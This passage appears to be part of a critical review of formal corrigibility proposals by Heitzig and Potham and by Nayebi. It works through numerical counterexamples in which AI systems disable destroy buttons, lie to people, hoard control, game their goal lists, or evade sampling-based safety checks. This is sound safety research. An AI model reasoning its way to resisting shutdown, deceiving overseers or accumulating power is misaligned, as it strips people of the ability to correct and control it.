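The AI also limits how many options it offers. In a standard model of imperfect choice, a person facing k options picks the one she wants with probability e^b / (e^b + k − 1), where b measures how carefully she chooses. Her power is greatest when k is about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1). With b at 3 and ζ at 2, the best menu has 19 options:

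| Options | Chance that she picks the right one | Power in bits | Channel capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 1 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 | 3.32 |
| 19 | 53% | **2.40** | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | **6.64** |

Channel capacity rises with every added option, so an AI maximizing it would make the menu as long as possible. Maximizing goal-attainment power avoids this, but if ζ is 2, the recommended menu is still long enough that the human, like any careful chooser, would choose wrongly almost half the time. If ζ is 5, the AI would offer about five options and the human would pick the right one 83% of the time. The symmetry argument for setting ζ to 2 is unrelated to how many mistakes people will tolerate.

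Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid where a locked door separates a person from the square she wants to reach. The AI was not told her goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. It first learned how a person would move toward each square, then learned to increase her power, with β rising to 5 during training. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of her way. This result shows that the objective can produce useful help without a specified task. The experiment gives no evidence about corrigibility, because the grid had only one person and no off switch, and nothing she might want conflicted with what the AI was doing.

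### Pausing and destroying the AI

Heitzig and Potham themselves give the clearest counterexample, in which an AI has one button that pauses it and another that destroys it. The AI can disable either button, and it assumes that the person will press each working button with a fixed probability at every step. They prove that for most settings, the AI disables the destroy button but keeps the pause button.

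Suppose that she can attain 100 goals with the AI's help and 90 without it. A working pause button adds one goal to the total, and two working buttons add two. With a discount of 0.99 and the simplest settings for the other layers, their formulas give these results:

- The AI keeps the pause button if it expects her to pause it less than about 9% of the time.
- If she pauses it 1% of the time, it keeps the destroy button only if the chance that she uses it is below about 1 in 1,200 per step.

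A more helpful AI tolerates a smaller chance of being paused. If the human could attain only 50 goals without the AI, it would disable the pause button whenever the chance of the button being used was above 1%. If she could attain only 10, the limit would be about 0.1%.

Under this score, people keep their stop buttons only as long as they seldom use them, because stopping the AI counts as one or two goals among a hundred, and a stopped AI can't help with any of the others. A corrigible AI would treat an order to stop as more than just another goal on the list.

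The same reasoning applies to other irreversible choices. In a 2025 example, the AI can give a person a pill that would put her into a permanent coma. If she can otherwise attain 100 goals, the AI gives her the pill only when the chance that she will take it is below about one in a million per step. Many people would approve of that, but the formula treats protecting her from the loss of the AI in the same way as protecting her from a coma.

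### Lies and unequal power

The AI may also mislead people about one another. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 example involves two people who each decide whether to cooperate. The numbers are each person's chance of attaining her goal:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| She defects | 1 | 1/6 |

Someone who expects the other person to defect does best by cooperating, which gives a 1/3 chance of success instead of 1/6. The AI can therefore tell each person that the other will defect. Both then cooperate, and each has a 75% chance of success. If they had correct beliefs, one would cooperate and have a 1/3 chance, while the other would defect and be certain to succeed. Because the formula gives more weight to the person with less power, the lie scores about 1.5 bits more than the truth.

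Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI predicts. This would discourage the lie in the example, but it covers only one kind of deception. Soares and colleagues had already rejected such case-by-case penalties in 2015.

Finally, the AI may gain more power than it gives. In another example from 2025, it opens boxes of switches that each control some feature of the world. Suppose every box contains ten switches, four with labels people can read and six with labels only the AI can read. The AI hands over the four and opens the next box, keeping the other six because handing them over would take time and wouldn't help anyone. After five boxes, people control 20 switches and the AI controls 30. It has no reason to flip its switches unless the next box won't open until it does, in which case it flips them.

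### Is any of this acceptable?

Heitzig and Potham list these behaviours and say it isn't clear that they are undesirable, since each occurs only when it increases human power as the formula measures it. They also think it debatable whether an AI gaining power is a problem if people gain power too. Their position is reasonable if the formula measures human power correctly. For example, people might well be worse off with an assistant they could destroy by accident than with one they could only pause.

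I don't think the defence works for a corrigibility objective, because people need to correct an AI mainly when something in it has gone wrong. The AI disables its destroy button based on its own estimate of how much it helps. If it actually lowers the number of attainable goals from 90 to 50 but believes it raises the number to 100, it still disables the button. It then also holds the extra switches, and may have misled the people who would have to act together to stop it. Carey's sign error led to the same kind of failure.

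Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of the world and of people's behaviour and goals, leading to "wishful thinking", and they call for independent researchers to attack the whole approach. They also propose making the AI assume that it may break down or become corrupted. If it became corrupted, it would try to minimize human power, so an AI planning for that possibility should have more reason to leave people a way of destroying it. Heitzig and Potham don't calculate how much more. They represent corruption by multiplying the power score by −1, so an AI that wrongly concluded it was already corrupted would work to reduce people's power. Harms's advice to be extremely cautious about minus signs seems to apply here.

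### Maximizing only partly

The number β is meant to protect people from errors in the score. Heitzig and Potham expect that their formula misses some aspects of power, and that an AI maximizing it fully might drive those aspects to terrible values. They therefore keep β finite, so that the AI favours actions with higher scores without always choosing the highest. This also lets it try actions that improve its model of the world.

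The protection is strongest when actions have similar scores. With β at 5, an action that scores a tenth of a bit higher than another is only 1.4 times as likely to be chosen. But a serious flaw in a formula usually gives a bad action a much higher score. If everything else is equal, the lie in the cooperation example is about 180 times as likely as the truth.

Lowering β would reduce this preference but make harmful accidents more common. Suppose that an AI has one good action and 1,000 bad ones that each score 2 bits less. With β at 5, each bad action is 1/1,024 as likely as the good one, but together they account for almost half of the AI's choices. Heitzig and Potham found a similar problem with the boxes. If some switches destroy the world, an AI with a finite β has some chance of flipping one. It should stop opening boxes once such switches become common enough, but it may open another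 by mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI plan as though its β were low, so that it allows for its own errors, and then act with a higher β. That would reduce accidents, but the higher β would bring back the stronger preference for any bad action that scores well.

### Who writes the list of goals

The score depends on which goals are listed. The axioms treat all goals alike, so a goal listed in many variants counts many times. Suppose the list contains seeing a doctor and painting a wall in any of 1,000 shades. An AI that keeps a person from seeing the doctor lowers that person's power by about 0.001 bits, and it can make up for this by offering one more shade. Turner's count of possible policies had the same weakness.

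Heitzig and Potham warn that this allows both honest mistakes and manipulation. An AI that could get every attainable goal listed in ten variants would raise a person's score by 3.3 bits without doing anything for her. With β at 5 and the simplest settings, it would be 100,000 times as likely to do so as to leave the list unchanged. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues confirm that an AI maximizing goal-attainment power can game the choice of its goals. They refer to a companion manuscript for an analysis of the failure and an architectural fix.

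One fix that Heitzig and Potham propose is to treat every possible continuation of events in the AI's model as a goal, instead of having designers list the goals. Nobody could then add variants to the list separately, though the AI's model of the world would still determine how finely it divides events. The fix also brings back the counterexample of the useless switches. Working switches allow far more continuations than working doors, so the AI would turn on the switches and lock the doors, as it would if it maximized channel capacity. Goal-attainment power had avoided this only because its list left out the arrangement of the switches.

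The alternative is to weight the goals by how likely people are to have them. Heitzig and Potham describe a version in which the AI starts with no view of a person's goals and learns about them. Depending on how fast it learns, it would behave more like an AI that keeps options open or more like an assistant that infers what the person wants. Weights would restore the importance of the doctor, but they would also make the AI's help depend on its being right about the person's goals, which Heitzig and Potham had set out to avoid.

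## Ranked safety terms with proofs

Heitzig and Potham's AI disables its destroy button if it expects to be helpful enough, because its score weighs the button against everything else people could attain. Nayebi tries to rule out such trades by scoring the AI on five separate terms, ranked so that no gain on the task term can make up for a loss on the safety terms above it. He then proves theorems about an AI that maximizes the weighted sum of these terms.

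### The five terms

The setting is a version of the off-switch game in which neither the AI nor the human sees the whole situation. The AI has the same three options as the robot in that game, but it also sends the human a message, and acting without approval disables the switch.

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | 1 if the AI waits, −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off |
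| U₂, switch access | Minus the change in the probability that the off switch works |
| U₃, truthfulness | 1 if everything in the AI's message is true, −1 otherwise |
| U₄, low impact | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary goals |
| U₅, task | How well things turn out for the task, between −B and B |

The low-impact term adapts Turner's penalty to an AI with incomplete information:

U₄ = −(1/k) Σ |E[uᵢ | the AI does nothing for a step] − E[uᵢ | its move and the human's reply]|

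Each of the k auxiliary goals, uᵢ, assigns each state of the world a number from 0 to 1. The averages are over the states the AI considers possible. Nayebi's examples of auxiliary goals include whether somebody could still switch the AI off and whether the AI's values are unchanged.

The AI maximizes α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅ and must leave gaps of a certain size:

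α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅ / c

Here c is the smallest nonzero impact that the fourth term can register. The task term needs a limit because an unlimited task reward can outweigh any finite penalty, as Nayebi pointed out in a January 2026 talk.

Suppose B is 1, there are ten auxiliary goals, and the AI knows whether each is met, so c is 0.1. Weights of 60, 50, 40, 30 and 1 then satisfy all three conditions.

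| What happens | U₁ | U₂ | U₃ | U₄ | U₅ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI waits, tells the truth and is shut down | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | −1 | **99** |
| It waits, tells the truth and does an approved task that changes one auxiliary goal | 60 | 0 | 40 | −3 | 1 | 98 |
| It waits but lies to get approval | 60 | 0 | −40 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| It disables the switch and acts | −60 | −50 | 40 | 0 | 1 | −69 |

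The task can change the score by at most 2 points. Acting without approval loses 120 points on deference alone, a lie loses 80, and even the smallest impact loses 3. If impacts could be arbitrarily small, no finite weight would satisfy the last condition, so Nayebi suggests rounding each impact up to a multiple of some fixed step.

None of the conditions protects the switch term in the same way, because the proof assumes that waiting never damages the switch. But an approved task might damage it. If a task makes the switch 3 percentage points less likely to work, the AI loses 1.5 points on the second term but can gain up to 2 on the task. After 20 such tasks, a switch that was perfect at first would work only 40% of the time. The designers can prevent this by also listing the switch among the auxiliary goals and rounding up its changes, but Nayebi leaves that optional.

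### What the one-round theorem rules out

The main theorem covers a single round. Under the three conditions, every optimal policy waits for the human, leaves the switch as reliable as it was, makes only true statements and has no measured impact. Within those limits, it does as well as possible on the task.

The proof takes a policy that sometimes acts without approval and replaces each unapproved action with waiting. With the example weights, each replacement gains at least 8 points even if everything else goes as badly as possible, so the original policy was not optimal. The same argument then replaces lies with true statements and high-impact messages with low-impact ones.

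Several earlier counterexamples don't apply to Nayebi's proposal. The robot in the off-switch game stops deferring if it is certain about its plan or if the human makes too many mistakes, but Nayebi's AI gets its points for waiting in either case. Carey's sign error would corrupt only the task term, so the AI would still wait. The proposal also has no shutdown reward to tune.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In Nayebi's example, the action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and a careless human approves everything, so the AI behaves corrigibly and the human still gets −2. His proof of an average benefit therefore needs Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution.

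The theorem also doesn't show that the AI obeys a shutdown order. The deference term rewards the AI for asking, and the rules of the game then make it stop if the human says so. An engineer would still have to build a switch that the AI can't ignore.

### True statements and approved tasks

Two counterexamples follow from the definitions of truth and impact. They come from working through the formulas, not from a published critic.

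The first concerns guesses. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that a bridge is safe, and the human will approve a delivery only if the AI tells her it is safe. The delivery is worth 1 if the bridge holds, and −1 if it collapses or she refuses. The AI gets 60 + 40 − 1 = 99 if it stays silent and 60 + 0.98 × 40 + 0.98, or about 100.2, if it declares the bridge safe, so it presents its guess as a fact. It would do so whenever the chance of being wrong was below about 2.4%.

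According to the theorem, every statement the AI makes is true. The proof works by replacing false statements with true ones, but an AI that can't see the condition of the bridge doesn't know which statements to replace. This failure is fairly mild, and a heavier weight on truthfulness would make it rarer.

The other counterexample is more serious and appears in the first two rows of the table. The AI scores 98 if the human approves a task that changes one auxiliary goal, and 99 if she shuts it down. It therefore has a reason to pick true facts that will make her shut it down, which the 2015 desiderata forbid. The proof assumes that the AI can always find a true message with no impact, and a message that provokes a shutdown meets that condition.

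Nayebi argues that the low-impact term blocks true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. This works only if the outcome affects the auxiliary goals. A goal such as keeping an old shed standing would discourage the AI from misleading the owner into demolishing it, but would also give the AI a reason to talk the owner out of a demolition she wants. If the only auxiliary goal concerned the off switch, the AI could demolish the shed at her request, but it would also lose nothing by misleading her into making that request.

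If the AI talks someone out of pressing the switch, even the auxiliary goal about shutdown keeps the same value. That goal measures the highest probability of shutdown that any behaviour by other people could produce, and the person could still press the switch.

### Learning and planning errors

Real developers would have to train an AI to estimate these terms, and it would not maximize them perfectly. Nayebi bounds the chance that the AI acts without approval, lies or has a measured impact in one round:

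P(failure) ≤ (planning error + 4 × model error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

Planning error is how far the AI's policy falls short of the best possible expected total. Model error is the largest difference, in any situation, between the AI's learned total and the true total. The margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃, which are 8, 48 and 1 in the example, reflect how much slack the weights leave in the three conditions. If both errors are 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 0.05 × 1.15, or about 6%, and doubling both errors doubles this bound.

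The abstract of Nayebi's paper describes learning each term to a given mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error anywhere, which is a much stronger assumption. Suppose the AI judges truthfulness correctly except for one false sentence, which it takes to be true. The model error is then 80 and the bound on the probability is several hundred, which is uninformative because probabilities never exceed 1. Heavier weights don't help because they magnify the error along with the margins.

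A low average error would not be enough for an AI that maximizes the total, so the theorem in effect assumes that the learned terms contain no serious counterexample.

### Many rounds

In the longer game, the AI proposes an action in each round, and a refusal shuts it down for good. It maximizes the sum of its totals over all rounds, with each later round counting γ times as much as the one before. Nayebi proves that if there are no learning or planning errors, the AI never acts without approval, never lies and never has a measured impact, however many rounds there are.

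The deference term shows why this result needs an extra condition. The AI gets 60 points for waiting in each round while it is running, and presumably none for deference once it is off. If γ is 0.9, staying on can be worth up to 540 points in later rounds. The AI loses only 80 points for a lie that prevents a shutdown, so it lies. It may therefore have a reason to get itself shut down in a single round but to stay on in a long game. The AI with a badly tuned reward in 2015 had much the same problem.

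Nayebi excludes this by requiring each of the three margins to be larger than

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ)

He calculates that suitable weights exist for γ up to one third if c is 1, its highest possible value. This limit seems too high. Increasing α₄ enlarges the third margin, but α₁, α₂ and α₃ must then increase too, and all of them enlarge the quantity that the margin must exceed. With the required order and gaps, γ must be below c/(9 + 2c). This bound is 1/11 at best and about 0.01 in the example with ten auxiliary goals, so the AI must care very little about anything after the present round.

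For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping (capping) the rewards. But clipping also shrinks the margins, and once γ reaches one half, no margin can be large enough.

One commenter questioned whether a ranking can work for an AI that plans ahead. In an uncertain world, almost any action has some effect on the expected value of the first term, so the AI would never consider the others. Nayebi answered that the safety terms test the present step and that only the task involves long-term planning. The commenter accepted this but thought it would be hard to build an AI that plans ahead for its task but not for safety. The theorem doesn't describe such an AI either, since its objective adds up all five terms over time.

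The other guarantees for the longer game are weak:

- **Errors.** The bound on failure grows by a factor of 1/γ with each round. If γ is 0.05, the sum over ten rounds is about 540 billion times as large as the term for the first round.
- **Loss of control.** Nayebi represents lost oversight as a meter that runs from 0 to 1. The chance that it exceeds a level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For levels close to 1 and ten rounds, this allows a probability of 95%.
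- **Benefit to people.** The guarantee applies only if the task goes as well as it possibly can in every round. In that case, the formula for the permitted error gives zero.
- **Sub-agents.** Any agent that the AI creates inherits the five terms, but this is part of how Nayebi defines the action of creating one. It doesn't cover a helper like Armstrong's if the AI assembles it from spare parts while a person approves each harmless-looking step.

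### A complete solution?

In July 2025, Nayebi called his proposal the first implementable framework for corrigibility and suggested ways of measuring each term in language models. In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi called it "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game", but added that it is not a turn-key solution for current language models. Nayebi also corrected the low-impact term. The first version compared the result of the AI's move with a world that stands still, so the AI would have lost points for changes it didn't cause. The later version compares it with a world where the AI does nothing and everything else carries on.

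Nayebi argues that a single reward can't satisfy all five desiderata. In his proof, the AI can take an action that permanently replaces its reward with a higher one. But his weighted sum is also a single reward. He replies that the gaps between the weights make the sum behave like a ranking. Those gaps stop the task from outweighing the safety terms, but they don't stop the AI from replacing the whole sum. The off-switch game he solves doesn't include an action that replaces the reward.

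Another commenter wanted a rule against killing everyone, since dead people can't correct an AI. Nayebi thought this could be one of the auxiliary goals in the low-impact term. The commenter objected that this term comes rather late in the ranking. Nayebi answered that it is still a hard constraint in effect, and that the rule could move up to the switch term. The low-impact term does outrank the task, but the order also matters when two safety terms conflict. With the example weights, an AI would lose between 3 and 30 points on the low-impact term for killing everyone and 80 points for a single false sentence.

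The published paper also addresses the worry that the AI might hoard ways of being switched off or propose a faulty sensor. The switch term penalizes any change in access, so the AI gains nothing by adding more. The AI's policy can't alter the baseline, because the baseline describes what happens when the AI does nothing. In practice, somebody has to estimate the baseline, and Nayebi suggests using separate monitors, so the problem of faulty sensors depends on how good those monitors are.

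Other researchers have not settled how much the proposal achieves. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which models oversight as a game between a human and an AI, cites it as provably meeting the corrigibility criteria. Hudson, in a version from August 2026, still maintains that no goals in the existing literature are both corrigible and competitive with ordinary ones. Nayebi's AI would struggle to be competitive because it has to ask before every action.

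Nayebi's solution is "complete" only in the narrow sense that it addresses each of the five desiderata in one formal model. Its ranking does prevent a bounded task reward from outweighing obedience. But the model assumes a working off switch and inherited values, and the proofs rely on an AI that knows which statements are true and can always find a message without impact.

### Checking an AI that someone has altered

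An attacker might overwrite the five terms. Nayebi proves that no program can examine every possible AI and its surroundings and always determine whether the AI will ever violate corrigibility. The proof is a short reduction to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop, which no general procedure can solve:

1. Take any program.
2. Build an AI that runs this program and otherwise does nothing.
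3. Have the AI violate corrigibility if the program stops.

A perfect checker for such AIs would also solve the halting problem. Nayebi extends the result to several proposed methods of oversight, including debates between AIs. The result doesn't prevent engineers from verifying a particular AI they have designed to be easy to check.

He argues that checking is possible if it covers only a limited number of steps. The checker simulates the AI many times, adds random noise to protect private data, and estimates how often a violation occurs. It classifies the AI as safe if the estimate is below one quarter.

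However, Nayebi's definition of safety requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero. An AI that violates corrigibility in 10% of runs would almost always pass. A lower threshold and more runs would catch that AI, but not one that misbehaves only when it randomly generates a particular 100-digit number. The method therefore works for an AI that behaves the same way every time or violates corrigibility often.

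Nayebi also presents the check as a way to keep an AI's internal workings secret, because it reveals only whether the AI is safe. But in his proof the checker runs the simulations itself, so it would need access to the AI. In his January talk, he recommended repeating such checks, which could catch violations that begin after an earlier check but would probably still miss rare ones.
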